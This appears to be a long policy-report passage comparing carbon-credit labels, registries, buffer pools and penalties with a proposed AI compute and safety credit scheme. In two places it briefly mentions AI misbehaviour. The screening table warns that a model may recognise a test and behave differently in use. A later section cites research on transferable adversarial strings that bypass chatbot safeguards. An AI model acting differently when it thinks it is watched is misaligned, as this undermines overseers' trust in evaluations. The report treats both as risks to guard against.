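Gold Standard shows why the Council needs the second tick. WWF and other environmental groups founded it in 2003 as a premium label for United Nations carbon credits, and it later became a programme that issues its own credits. Its projects must benefit local development as well as the climate. For a long time, buyers who wanted to avoid poor credits could choose Gold Standard for its reputation.

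The Council has approved at least eight of Gold Standard's methods and refused twelve. For efficient cooking stoves, it approved a method that meters the energy each household uses, but refused early versions of a simplified method. Independent research supports the metered method. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) estimated that stove projects had received about nine times as many credits as they should have on average, but only about 1.5 times as many under Gold Standard's metered method.

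Gold Standard's local benefits are a separate kind of quality from the accuracy of its carbon claims. A stove that spares a family from smoke is worth having even if its credits overstate the carbon saved. But a company that uses those overstated credits to offset its own emissions releases more carbon than the stove prevented.

### Does the label select better credits?

The refusals mostly match the outside evidence on over-crediting. The Council refused the methods that had let wind farms earn many credits they didn't need. Its approvals are harder to judge. VM0048 may still leave some projects with too many credits. The Council has also approved several methods for managing American forests, a type of project for which Probst and colleagues found no significant reduction in emissions. Their evidence came from California's programme, which has different rules, so it doesn't prove the Council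 wrong, but it does put the burden of proof on those who defend the approved methods.

A direct test would compare labelled and unlabelled projects, each with similar places that had no project. No such study appears to exist yet, partly because it would need several years of results and many labelled projects are too new. For now, the case for the label rests on its better rules, and there is little evidence that labelled projects achieve more.

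Screening by method also leaves good and bad projects mixed together. Suppose half the projects under an approved method deliver all the reductions they claim and the other half deliver 20%. The method delivers 60% on average, which may be far better than the rest of the market. But a company that buys from a single project has an even chance of getting credits that deliver only 20% of the claimed reductions. The weaker projects probably cost less to run, so they gain more from any price increase from the label.

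### What buyers pay for the label

ICVCM says that labelled credits cost up to 25% more on average, citing the market firms ClearBlue Markets and Calyx Global. Calyx Global sells ratings, and ICVCM has an interest in showing that its label is valuable.

Simple price comparisons can also mislead because labelled credits come from different types of project. The label at first applied mainly to cheap landfill gas projects, and later to tree planting and other more expensive projects. Suppose 90% of labelled credits come from landfills at \$5 each and 10% from tree planting at \$25, for an average of \$7. If the shares change to 20% and 80%, the average rises to \$21 although neither price has changed. Such a shift may explain much of the increase described in Carbon Pulse's *Quality-tagged carbon credit prices triple year-on-year in Q1* (2026).

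The most careful estimate available is smaller. *How does the market value CCP-approved carbon credits?* (Wang, 2026) analysed more than 70,000 prices and adjusted for project type, location, registry, year of the reduction and trade size. The label was associated with a price 8% higher in a conservative statistical model and 14% higher in a more flexible one. The average credit sold for \$6.10 in 2025, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Sylvera State of Carbon Credits 2025*, so the label would add about 50 to 85 cents.

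Wang works for Abatable, which helps companies buy carbon credits. Her data mix completed sales with brokers' quotes and sellers' listings, and a seller can list a labelled credit at a high price without finding a buyer. She also acknowledges that well-run projects might have sold for more even without the label, so some of the price difference may reflect quality that buyers could already see.

The Council's decisions could be used to separate the two effects. When it approves a method, some existing credits immediately gain the label, although the projects behind them have not changed. A researcher could compare their price change with that of similar credits that did not gain the label. ICVCM reports that prices of landfill-gas credits rose 35% after approval in 2024, but without a control group, the rise could have had other causes. Argus, which publishes commodity prices, found that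 prices of labelled credits were broadly steady in 2025. Market participants told it that buyers were not yet willing to pay extra for labelled landfill-gas credits.

Even the 14% looks low if the label selects much better credits. Suppose 60% of labelled stove credits represent real reductions, compared with 30% of unlabelled ones. A buyer who wanted real reductions would pay twice as much for a labelled credit. If buyers pay only 14% more, either they don't believe the difference is that large or most of them don't care. Green Earth's *VCM prices diverge as integrity becomes the new currency* describes a report on more than 1,000 projects that similarly found that credits for removing carbon from the air cost more than credits for avoiding emissions, whatever their quality scores. A price premium is therefore evidence of what buyers like, but only weak evidence of quality.

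### Why a certifier may reveal little more than a pass

Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a certifier may earn most by revealing almost nothing, even though a buyer would learn more from an exact measure of quality than from a pass. In his model, sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A single certifier can observe quality perfectly, and it announces in advance what it will charge and disclose.

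Suppose quality $q$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a credit is worth $100q$ dollars to buyers. If the certifier publishes the exact quality of every credit, only the better sellers will pay for certification. The most profitable fee is \$25. Sellers with $q$ above 0.5 pay it, and buyers offer \$25 for an uncertified credit because they know its quality is between 0 and 0.5. A seller exactly at 0.5 nets \$25 either way, since a certified credit sells for \$50 before the fee. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of \$12.50 per seller.

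Now suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, which gives buyers no new information. If buyers assume the worst of any seller without a certificate, they will pay nothing for an uncertified credit and \$50, the average value, for a certified one. Every seller will therefore pay up to \$50 for a certificate, and the certifier earns about four times as much as it did by disclosing everything.

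Some credits may do harm. For example, a safety credit could let its buyer keep weak safeguards in return for an improvement that never happened. The certifier then does best to reject the harmful credits and give all the others the same pass. This minimum standard can still keep a market from collapsing, but sellers gain nothing by exceeding it, and buyers can't tell a credit that barely passed from an excellent one.

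Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. His result for a single certifier assumes that it seeks profit, so it applies poorly to ICVCM, where foundations pay for much of the work. ICVCM's label is coarse mainly because it judges methods. The model is more relevant to a private company that might one day sell a safety label to AI developers. Such a company could advertise that it keeps its customers' results strictly secret, and profit from that secrecy.

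### Agencies that grade single projects

Carbon rating agencies provide detail that a pass-or-fail label omits. They assess individual projects and sell their reports to prospective buyers. MSCI's *Carbon Project Ratings*, for example, combine scores on six criteria into a rating from AAA to CCC.

But the agencies often disagree. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned a study of four agencies and drew on it in *Rating the Raters* (2023). According to Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*, one forest project in the Amazon received a high ranking of Tier 1 from Sylvera, but a D from Calyx Global and a C from BeZero. Trellis compares ratings for only three projects, too few to show how often the agencies disagree this much.

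The agencies disagree partly because they measure different things. Forliance's *Carbon Credit Ratings* points out that MSCI includes benefits to wildlife and local communities in its main rating, while Sylvera and Calyx Global score them separately. *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego, 2023) found that the fourth agency, Renoster, examined leakage, which occurs when protecting one forest drives loggers into another, but left it out of its score. The paper judged Calyx Global's approach the strictest. But it did not compare the agencies' data or calculations, and it could not fully reconstruct from public information how any agency reached its ratings.

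Ratings of whole companies also disagree. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) reports that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between different agencies' environmental, social and governance scores for companies. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a large sample of carbon projects. Academic estimates for the same forests had a correlation of only 0.4, so the agencies' disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect carelessness. Agreement wouldn't prove the agencies right, because those that rely on the same satellite maps could make the same mistake.

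International Carbon Registry made ratings compulsory in June 2026. *iCR's New Integrity Stack Sets a Carbon Market First* (2026) says that every project in the registry will carry an MSCI rating and a risk assessment from Kita, a carbon insurance firm. The rating covers additionality, permanence and how well the developer runs the project. Kita assesses the risk that the project will fail to deliver its credits or will later lose the carbon it stored, and buyers can take out insurance. Accredited verifiers still have to check every project.

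Unlike with voluntary ratings, a developer can't hide a poor rating by declining to be rated, or approach several agencies and publish only the best result. But the announcement sets no minimum grade, so a project could apparently join with a CCC rating. Because every rating comes from MSCI, buyers won't see whether another agency would disagree. Having a second agency rate a random sample of projects would reveal this at a modest cost.

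### Green electricity and the claim behind the label

Green-e, a label run by the American non-profit Center for Resource Solutions, has certified renewable electricity since 1997. The owner of a wind or solar farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates, separately from the electricity. A company that buys the certificate can claim to use renewable power, even though its physical electricity supply stays the same.

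Every year, an auditor compares the certificates a Green-e seller has bought with those it has sold, so that nobody sells the same megawatt-hour twice. Green-e also reviews the seller's advertising and checks that the power came from an eligible plant in roughly the right period and that no utility has used the certificate to meet a legal quota. Most of these questions have definite answers, and a meter records how much electricity the plant produced.

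Green-e generally requires plants to have started operating within the past 15 years. This rule excludes old hydroelectric dams, but it doesn't show that the certificates caused anyone to build the newer plants. *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market* (Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein, 2014) modelled the finances of wind projects and concluded that voluntary certificate sales were unlikely to change investment decisions.

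Green-e succeeds at a narrower task than many customers probably imagine. An AI label could similarly confirm that a company held enough compute allowances for its GPU-hours and that nobody else used the same allowances. The company would mislead customers if it then advertised the label as proof that it had reduced anyone's computing.

### How free entry eroded the fair-trade premium

A successful label can attract so many producers that each gains little from it. Fair-trade buyers must pay certified growers at least a minimum price, and any group of growers that meets the standard can apply for certification. But certification doesn't guarantee a buyer at that price, and growers have to sell whatever fair-trade buyers don't take at the ordinary price.

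*Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) compares prices for similar coffee using about 13 years of sales by an association of coffee cooperatives in Guatemala. The association sold some certified coffee as fair trade and some through ordinary channels. When world prices were very low in the early 2000s, coffee sold as fair trade earned about 60 cents more a pound. But averaged over all the certified coffee, the premium was only about 4 cents a pound for the whole period and less than 2 cents in the last five years. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound, so growers gained little or nothing on average.

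Free entry explains the result. Let $s$ be the share of certified coffee that sells at the premium price, $\pi$ the premium per pound and $c$ the cost of certification per pound. Growers keep joining while certification pays, and stop when

$$s\pi = c.$$

With a premium of 10 cents a pound and a certification cost of 3 cents, growers stop joining when only 30% of certified coffee sells as fair trade. Raising the premium to 60 cents doesn't help them for long, because more growers join until the share falls to 5%. Consumers still pay the full premium on each pound they buy, but growers spend the gain on certifying coffee that nobody buys as fair trade.

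The carbon label has no guaranteed price, so an oversupply would lower the premium on every labelled credit. ICVCM reports that 522 projects under Verra's programme could issue more than 273 million credits using approved methods. That exceeds the 168 million credits of all kinds that buyers retired in 2025, but the projects would issue theirs over several years.

Falling premiums are harmless if sellers had to make real improvements to qualify. The premium then settles near the cost of the improvement, as in any competitive market. In the coffee case, much of the cost was the certification itself. The same could happen with an AI safety label if low-risk companies could qualify without changing their products. They would compete the premium down to the cost of the paperwork, and a developer that needed \$10 million of new safeguards to qualify would no longer find it worthwhile. The labelling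 body would do better to set separate standards for different kinds of system than to limit the number of companies that can apply.

### A draft screen for AI credits

A labelling body for AI credits could borrow the Council's two ticks and add a third for the individual credit. The Council judges methods because there are thousands of carbon projects. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an AI labelling body could examine each claim. The table sets out a possible screen.

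| Level | Condition | Ground for refusal | Can anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | The programme assigns verifiers | Developers choose their own, or the fee depends on the result | Yes, from contracts |
| Programme | Buyers can read the verifier's full findings on the credit | Only the seller receives them | Yes |
| Method | An outside body sets the baseline | Developers can move it by changing their own records or forecasts | The rule can be checked, but not whether the baseline is right |
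| Method | The work depends on the credit | A law required it, the developer had already planned it, or customers would pay for it | Laws and public plans, but not private plans |
| Method | The improvement is at least twice the likely measurement error | The improvement is smaller | Compute at inspected sites, and common safety failures |
| Credit | The logs cover every chip | Meters or chip counts disagree with the logs | At known sites only |
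| Credit | Customers use the version that the verifier tested | The two versions differ | During an inspection, but not afterwards without continuous access |
| Credit | The model behaves in use as it did in the test | The model seems to have recognised the test | No |

Eight of Alder's ten efficiency credits came from a software upgrade that the company had already scheduled. The labelling body would ask for Alder's schedule, find the upgrade and refuse to label those eight.

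The other two represent a real saving of 2 million GPU-hours. But a 6% error on the 90 million that Alder used is 5.4 million, so the labelling body must refuse these credits as well. If Alder's meters were accurate to 1%, the error would be 0.9 million, the saving would be more than twice that, and both credits would pass. A developer that wants the label therefore has a reason to pay for better meters. But Alder could also have left the upgrade out of the schedule it gave the body, and the body would then have passed all ten credits.

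The screen should allow outcomes between approval and rejection. The Council's time limit on credits for gas leaks would suit AI well, because a safeguard that is unusual today may be standard practice next year. An approval could expire after 12 months unless the programme showed that most developers still hadn't adopted the safeguard. The labelling body could also require changes before approving a method, as the Council did for forests with little deforestation. If it then approved the revised method, credits issued under the old one should stay unlabelled. Otherwise developers could issue as many credits as possible under lax rules and wait for the label.

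The certification body should refuse some methods without a detailed assessment. No test can confirm that a measure reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, so labeling a credit for that reduction would make the number look more reliable than it is. The body should also refuse any method that lets one developer's safety surplus make up for another's weak protection against the same attackers.

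To avoid Lizzeri's problem, the body should publish the figures behind every pass. For a compute credit, these would include the measured use, the estimated error and the baseline. For a safety credit, they would include the number of trials, the tools the model could use and the result of every registered test. If two laboratories disagreed, the body could publish both results and let the programme issue credits only for the smaller improvement. Developers would object that such details help attackers, but the body could withhold the test questions and descriptions of particular weaknesses and still publish how often the model failed.

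The table's last condition would block most safety credits for now, since no one can reliably show that a model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test. The labelling body might be tempted to waive a condition that no developer could meet. ICVCM faced a similar choice when it found that none of the existing forest-protection credits were good enough, and it left them all unlabelled.

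## Recording credits and keeping them valid

A premium label describes a credit as it was on the day the labelling body approved it. If Birch buys one of Alder's safety credits a year later, Alder may have changed its model fifty times since the test, and another company may have sold credits for the same improvement. Birch can find this out only if someone recorded what the credit covered and kept the record up to date.

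### What the registry has to record

Carbon trading records are fairly simple. Under Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process*, the registry makes sure each project is unique, numbers the credits, tracks their retirement and publishes the documents. An AI registry would need more detail, because a developer can change a model without changing its name.

| Entry | What it contains | Can it change later? |
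|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Registry code and serial number | No |
| Boundary | The service, data centres and period that the claim covers | No |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the tested model, the model it was built from, and its tools and filters | No |
| Method | Version of the rules, and the baseline | No |
| Verifier | Name, date of signature and accreditation | Only the accreditation |
| Holder | Alder, then Birch | Yes |
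| Status | Active, suspended, expired, cancelled or retired | Yes |
| Retirement | Date, company and the claim it made with the credit | No, once entered |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from the model's files. If Alder changes a single number in the model, the code changes. But Alder could keep the model unchanged and remove the filter that blocks dangerous requests, so the registry must also record the filters and tools. The fingerprint identifies the version the verifier tested, but it doesn't show which version customers are using.

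Some carbon credit systems put information like this in the serial number itself. A sample in Cloverly's *What do I enter for the registry serial number range* shows that Verra's numbers include a country code and two dates. Governments chose a similar approach for the emissions reductions that countries trade under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023), from the United Nations climate secretariat, lists five parts that every identifier must contain, including the trading scheme, the selling country and the year of the reduction.

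The secretariat has since recommended a shorter identifier made up only of the registry's code and the serial numbers, with everything else stored alongside. UNFCCC's *Communication standards for interoperability and recommended practices for transactions* (2025) explains that some traded reductions belong to no scheme, and that the four-digit scheme codes will eventually run out. An AI registry should use the same format, because developers rename their products and buy one another.

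### One saving, two claims

Alder's real saving in the earlier example was 2 million GPU-hours. Suppose Alder rents its chips from a cloud company, which notices that its data centre used 2 million fewer GPU-hours than expected and registers the same saving as an efficiency project with a different registry. Both companies have accurate meters and both sets of credits have unique serial numbers, but the two registries have now issued four credits for a saving worth two.

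Carbon traders call this double issuance. *No Double Counting*, the policy of a small carbon registry called Assidium, covers cases where two projects have overlapping accounting boundaries. Assidium's checks include searching the internet by activity, country and year. Those searches would probably miss Alder's duplicate, because one company calls the work a software upgrade and the other calls it data-centre management.

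An AI registry could check whether a saving of GPU-hours has been claimed twice by searching for other claims that cover the same data centre in the same months, provided registries share their boundary records. It couldn't search for the saved hours themselves, because unused hours leave no job logs. A simpler rule would let only the company that runs the model claim a saving, and require the cloud company to sign away its own claim before the registry issues credits. Safety credits need a similar rule, because a model's developer and a company that builds a product on it could both claim the same fall in harmful answers.

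### When two countries count the same saving

Suppose two countries each cap their companies at 100 million GPU-hours. Companies in the first country use 90 million and sell the spare 10 million to the second country, whose companies use 110 million. The second country subtracts the purchase and reports 100 million. If the first country still reports 90 million, it can let its companies use another 10 million. Both countries then report that they met their caps, although their companies used 210 million GPU-hours in total and the combined cap is 200 million.

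The Paris Agreement's remedy is a "corresponding adjustment". Under the rules drafted in UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021), the seller adds the amount it sold to its own emissions, and the buyer subtracts the amount it used from its own. In the example, the first country would have to report 100 million GPU-hours after the sale and would have nothing spare.

A central database compares the amount one country reports selling with the amount the other reports acquiring. Experts review any mismatch, but the UNFCCC decision requires them to be "non-punitive" and forbids them to judge whether the underlying activity was adequate. According to the UNFCCC guidance, a country's registry can also switch off some checks on individual transfers and let a transfer proceed after a failed check, although the system will still warn the other registry.

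Governments also made an exception for some old credits from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the United Nations scheme that credited Indian wind farms. When a country uses these credits towards its climate target, the project's host country doesn't have to make the adjustment (UNFCCC, 2022), so both countries can count the same reduction.

This accounting could work for AI compute credits only in countries with national compute caps to adjust, and no country has one yet. Even then, it wouldn't work for safety credits, because there is no national total of safety to subtract a sale from. Governments would instead have to agree that each safety credit counts in only one named country.

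### What ends a credit's validity

A company's past compute use doesn't change, so an allowance handed over for last year's GPU-hours needs correcting only if someone finds that the meter readings were wrong. A safety finding, however, can lapse even if the verifier made no mistake.

An update can weaken a safeguard that worked in the test, and new tools can make the same behaviour more harmful. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone may also discover a flaw that was there all along.

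The flaw is the hardest of these to deal with, because it casts doubt on past as well as future credits. Suppose Alder receives a safety credit at the end of each month, covering that month. An update in June doesn't affect the credit for May. But if a researcher discovers in June that a simple phrase has always unlocked the model, the May credit was never worth anything either. Issuing credits only for completed months therefore protects them against later updates, but not against flaws that were there all along.

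A scheme can respond in several ways, which put the loss on different people.

| Response | Effect on the credit | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | It stops counting on a date fixed in advance | The buyer, who should have paid less for it |
| Re-testing | It continues only if the model passes again | The developer pays for the test, and the holder loses the credit if the model fails |
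| Suspension | Nobody can trade or use it during an investigation | The holder, who may need it for a deadline |
| Cancellation | The registry removes it permanently | The holder, or the public if a company has already used it |
| Seller liability | The developer must replace it | The developer, or the buyer or public if the developer can't pay |

The right expiry date depends on how quickly findings stop being valid. If 5% of the remaining valid findings lapse each month, 86% are still valid after three months but only 54% after a year. Quarterly expiry would be safer, but at \$2 million for each assessment, a developer would pay \$8 million a year to stay certified. The scheme could instead set a longer period and require an immediate re-test after a major change, such as new tools or an open release. The standard-setter would have to define "major", because developers could otherwise describe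 major changes as minor.

The CDM issued temporary credits for planting trees, which buyers had to replace when they expired. Forestry made up about 1% of CDM projects, and the temporary credits had few buyers. The expiry dates were probably only part of the reason, since the European Union's carbon market excluded all forestry credits. Countries can't use the temporary credits towards their Paris targets either, according to the UNFCCC.

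Cancellation works best before anyone has used the credit. ERS's *Registry Operations*, the rules of a small carbon registry, provides for cancellation after a reversal or certain cases of double counting. But if Birch has already used ten credits to cover ten million extra GPU-hours, cancelling them corrects the record without undoing the extra computing, so someone still has to supply ten valid credits to replace them.

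Making the seller do this gives the developer a reason to maintain its safeguards after the sale. The requirement fails if the developer has left the scheme, as the Kariba forest project did, or has gone bankrupt. In California's carbon market, a polluter used bankruptcy to escape its obligation to hand over permits. An AI scheme could hold back part of the sale price until the credit expires, so that the money is available even if the developer has left or gone bankrupt.

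### What happened to California's buffer pool

A buffer pool spreads losses across all the sellers. California's forest programme requires credited carbon to stay in the trees for 100 years, and under the current rules each project puts between 8.7% and 19.2% of its credits into a common pool. When a fire destroys credited trees, the regulator retires one credit from the pool for each tonne lost. Buyers keep their credits, which remain backed by stored carbon as long as the pool has enough credits left.

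Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, examined whether the pool held enough credits to cover wildfire losses. Projects had contributed 31 million credits, about 19% of them for wildfire. Using satellite maps and official reports, the researchers estimated that fires in six projects had destroyed between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits. In less than ten years, those losses had equaled 95% to 114% of the wildfire share, which was meant to last a century.

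The contribution rates probably explain part of this. A forest in upstate New York pays the same rate for fire risk as one in the dry American West. Badgley and colleagues knew of no published analysis that justified the rates, and journalists who interviewed the designers suspected the rates were educated guesses.

The pool was still far from empty, because credits set aside for other risks can also cover fires. Keith (2021), in *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects*, argued that contributions from new projects had more than kept pace with losses. The article was published by The Climate Trust, which works on carbon projects. New projects also add forests that can burn, and the pool later shrank. Badgley (2024), in *California’s shrinking buffer pool*, reported from official data that the pool had lost more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter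 and 0.97 million in the next.

Badgley (2025) reports in *California’s forest offset program has a reporting problem* that fires had used up almost 40% of the pool by September 2025, about twice the share set aside for them. City Journal's *Wildfires Are Burning California’s Climate Offsets* puts the area of enrolled land burned in 2026 at nearly 80,000 acres. In July, Badgley (2026) estimated in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* that losses at one Oregon project will probably use up more than 500,000 credits, or about 2% of what remains in the pool.

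Most of these figures come from CarbonPlan, a non-profit that has criticised the programme for years, but a university team reached a similar conclusion by using forest plots, satellite data and machine learning to predict losses over the next century. UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* reports that the pool would need to be about six times larger on average, with a range of 2.2 to 8 times, to cover the existing projects. If contributions rose sixfold, a project that now gives up 15% of its credits would have to give up 90%. The researchers suggest choosing forests in places with lower risk.

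Slow reporting made the pool look healthier than it was. Projects have 23 months to report what a fire destroyed. Five years after a 2020 fire in Oregon, neither the owner nor the regulator had published the loss, which Badgley expected to shrink the pool by roughly another 10%. The regulator had said the project reported the fire properly and that the information was not public for technical reasons. An AI registry should mark credits as suspended as soon as a developer reports a serious flaw, without waiting for the final count.

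The rules for measuring a loss can also protect the pool by making estimates less accurate. Under a 2026 draft, California's post-fire estimates would have to err towards overstating the carbon still in the trees, so that fewer credits leave the pool. CFCC, a coalition of forest owners, called this a directional bias, which seems right. An AI scheme with a similar rule would treat a damaged safeguard as partly working whenever the evidence was unclear.

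Credits in a pool may also be unavailable when someone needs them. Since August 2026, fires have burned more than a quarter of Rimba Raya, a large forest project in Indonesia. Badgley (2026), in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*, estimates the loss at about 556,000 credits. The project has contributed 3.8 million credits to Verra's buffer pool, easily enough to cover the loss, but Verra has put all of them on hold, possibly because of the project's legal troubles. Nobody outside Verra knows which credits will be used instead.

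### A flaw shared by many models

Suppose an AI scheme issues 1,000 credits and withholds 150 of them, so that developers sell 850. If scattered problems void 10% of all the credits, 900 good ones remain to back the 850 that developers sold. If a single flaw voids 40%, only 600 good credits remain, and the scheme is 250 short. With a share $w$ withheld and a share $v$ voided, the shortfall on $N$ credits is

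$$N(v - w),$$

whenever $v$ is greater than $w$.

A pool can therefore fail even if its designers estimate the average loss correctly. If 100 models have ten credits each, and each model independently has a 10% chance of losing its credits, the average loss is 10% and a 15% pool runs out about 4% of the time. If instead there is a 25% chance of a flaw that voids 40% of the credits, and no other losses occur, the average loss is still 10% but the pool runs out 25% of the time. Doubling the pool to 30% would make these failures smaller but no less frequent.

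Forests have a similar weakness. Badgley and colleagues identified 20 Californian projects that store carbon in tanoak, a tree that sudden oak death kills in large numbers. In their three scenarios, the losses would use up 82%, 110% or 159% of everything set aside to cover losses from disease and insects over a century. These are projections, and the regulator had not yet confirmed any losses from disease.

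AI models probably have more in common than forests do. Many companies build products on the same few underlying models, and developers use similar training methods and safeguards. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that strings of characters designed to bypass the safeguards of openly available models also worked on several commercial chatbots. The attack rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude, so a shared flaw need not affect every model, but 40% is a plausible figure.

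The scheme could limit how many credits depend on any one underlying model. A 15% pool could cover the failure of one underlying model only if none backed more than 15% of the credits. This is impossible with only five underlying models, because at least one must back 20% or more. The scheme could still use the registry's record of what each model was built from to find all the affected credits quickly.

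Seller liability would be harder to meet at the same time, because all the affected developers would need replacements at once and other companies would already own the remaining good credits. For safety credits, even a large enough buffer pool would correct only the accounts, because one developer's spare credit doesn't protect another developer's users. A buffer pool suits compute savings better, because one saved GPU-hour can replace another on the same type of chip.

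### Repairing a market with too many permits

Even accurately recorded credits can lose their value if a scheme issues more than companies need. When the European Union's carbon market opened in 2005, governments set the number of permits without reliable data on how much companies emitted. The first verified figures, in 2006, showed that companies had more permits than they needed, and the price fell from about €30 by more than half within weeks. Companies couldn't carry these permits over into 2008, so by the end of 2007 they were almost worthless.

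The EU allowed carry-over in the next phase, but the 2008 recession cut emissions, and companies also used more than a billion international credits. By 2013, the scheme had a surplus of about 2 billion permits and the price had dropped below €5. The EU postponed some auctions, and in 2019 it opened a reserve that automatically holds permits back when the surplus is too large. The EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the reserve's permits in 2023, and the price passed €100 that year. Christoph notes that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, though subsidies for renewable energy also contributed.

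The market survived because the law still required companies to hand over permits every year, and the authority behind that law could reduce the supply of permits. A voluntary AI scheme would have neither advantage.

Letting companies save unused permits is riskier for compute than for carbon. Suppose a regulator issues 1,000 compute permits a year and the industry uses 900 in the first year. If the other 100 expire, the price will probably collapse, because there are enough for everyone. If companies can save them, the price falls less, but the industry can use 1,100 permits' worth of compute the next year. Better training methods also let companies do more with saved permits. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a permit saved for two years will produce results that would have taken eight permits when it was issued. The regulator could let permits lose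 part of their value each year, which would discourage hoarding without making every unused permit worthless at once.

California's latest correction shows how a surplus can return. In May 2026, the state removed about 118 million allowances from its 2027 to 2030 budgets because an updated emissions inventory indicated that the budgets had been too high. But ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* reports that the state also created a separate pool of about 118 million allowances for factories that invest in cutting their own emissions. Critics feared this would weaken the cap. Officials agreed to evaluate the plan before issuing any of these allowances, and to propose rules by July 2028 for taking them back from factories that break their promises.

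Another change would help an AI scheme that mixes allowances with baseline credits. When a Californian company uses an offset credit, the regulator now retires one allowance from the following year's budget. In the earlier example, developers exceeded a 1,000-unit compute cap by using 100 efficiency credits, most of them empty. Under California's rule, the regulator would issue only 900 allowances the next year. Empty credits could then bring computing forward by a year, but they couldn't raise the two-year total above 2,000 units.

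### When the largest buyer leaves

The CDM had a registry, accredited verifiers and a long list of approved methods, but its main customers were in another jurisdiction. The CDM and a smaller sister scheme issued more than 2 billion credits, and companies in the EU's carbon market used over a billion of them. Europe then restricted the credits because of concerns about their quality, as Badgley and colleagues recount. The price fell from around €20 in 2008 to below €1 by the end of 2012.

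The Paris Agreement restored only a little of this demand. According to UNFCCC, countries may use old CDM credits only from projects registered since the start of 2013, and only towards their first national targets. Earlier credits lost their value through no fault of their owners, and no verifier had found new problems with them. An AI credit that is useful only because one government accepts it would be just as exposed to a change in that government's rules.

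Governments can also cut off supply, as Indonesia did when it halted carbon credit exports in 2022. *Indonesia clears forestry projects to issue carbon credits after three-year freeze* (Jain, 2026) reported in July that four forestry projects had become the first approved since the halt. Under Paris Agreement accounting, a country must add the reductions it sells to its own emissions and may then miss its target, which gives it a reason to hold back exports. A country with a compute cap could similarly stop its data centres from selling permits abroad if its own developers ran short.

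Buyers can plan for a freeze on new credits, but they have little protection if a government withdraws approval for credits it has already sold. Governments addressed this risk at the 2024 climate talks, and Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024) lists what an approval must now specify, including when the selling country may change it and how the change will avoid double counting. An AI registry could record those terms with each exported credit and block transfers of credits that lack them.

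## Auditing, penalties and trials before trading begins

A registry can cancel a false credit, but if that were the worst penalty, a dishonest developer would profit when nobody noticed and break even when somebody did. A scheme therefore needs someone with the power to impose penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

### How large a penalty has to be

Take the developer that saves \$40 million when its risk multiplier is 0.8 instead of 1.2. Suppose a regulator audits 10% of claims, and an audit detects 80% of the false ones. A developer that lies to get the lower multiplier then has an 8% chance of being caught. Let $G$ be its gain, $a$ the share of claims audited, $d$ the share of false claims that an audit detects, and $F$ everything the developer loses if caught, including the \$40 million. Lying doesn't pay if

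$$a \times d \times F > G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F > \frac{\$40 \text{ million}}{0.1 \times 0.8} = \$500 \text{ million}.$$

| Claims audited | False claims detected in an audit | Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% | \$1 billion |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | \$500 million |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | \$400 million |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | \$200 million |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | \$50 million |

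If auditors checked only one claim in ten, the penalty would have to be \$400 million, even if they caught every false claim they checked. A \$50 million penalty would be enough if they checked every claim, even with imperfect audits. A carbon programme with thousands of projects could hardly afford to audit them all. But if AI developers made ten claims a year and each audit cost \$2 million, auditing every claim would cost \$20 million, half of what a developer could earn from one false claim.

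The regulator may also fail to collect the full \$500 million penalty. A start-up with \$150 million can't lose more than that, so an 8% chance of being caught costs it at most \$12 million on average. A large company could pay, but the regulator might hesitate to impose that much for one false claim, or a court might reduce it. If the regulator collects the full penalty in only one case out of five and nothing in the others, the average cost of lying falls from \$40 million to \$8 million.

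Christoph would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Escalation adds little when detection is rare. If each lie has an 8% chance of being caught, a developer that lies once a year will go more than 12 years on average before its first penalty, and about 25 before its second.

Audits can also wrongly find against honest developers. If this happens in a share $e$ of audits of honest claims, lying increases the chance of punishment only by $a(d - e)$, so the condition becomes

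$$F > \frac{G}{a(d-e)}.$$

For a compute count with $d = 0.8$ and $e = 0.05$, the penalty rises only slightly, to \$533 million. Safety audits could be much less accurate. With $d = 0.5$ and $e = 0.3$, the penalty must exceed \$2 billion. Honest developers would then expect to lose \$60 million on every claim, so sensible ones would stay out of the scheme.

### The Surat pollution market

The environmental regulator in Gujarat, where the experiment with factory auditors took place, had a similar problem with penalties. It could close a polluting plant but seldom did, and plants couldn't predict when it would. In 2019, it started a market for particulate pollution in and around Surat, a city of 7 million. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 318 large plants, most of them in the textile industry. Of these,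 162 were assigned to the market and 156 stayed under the existing limits.

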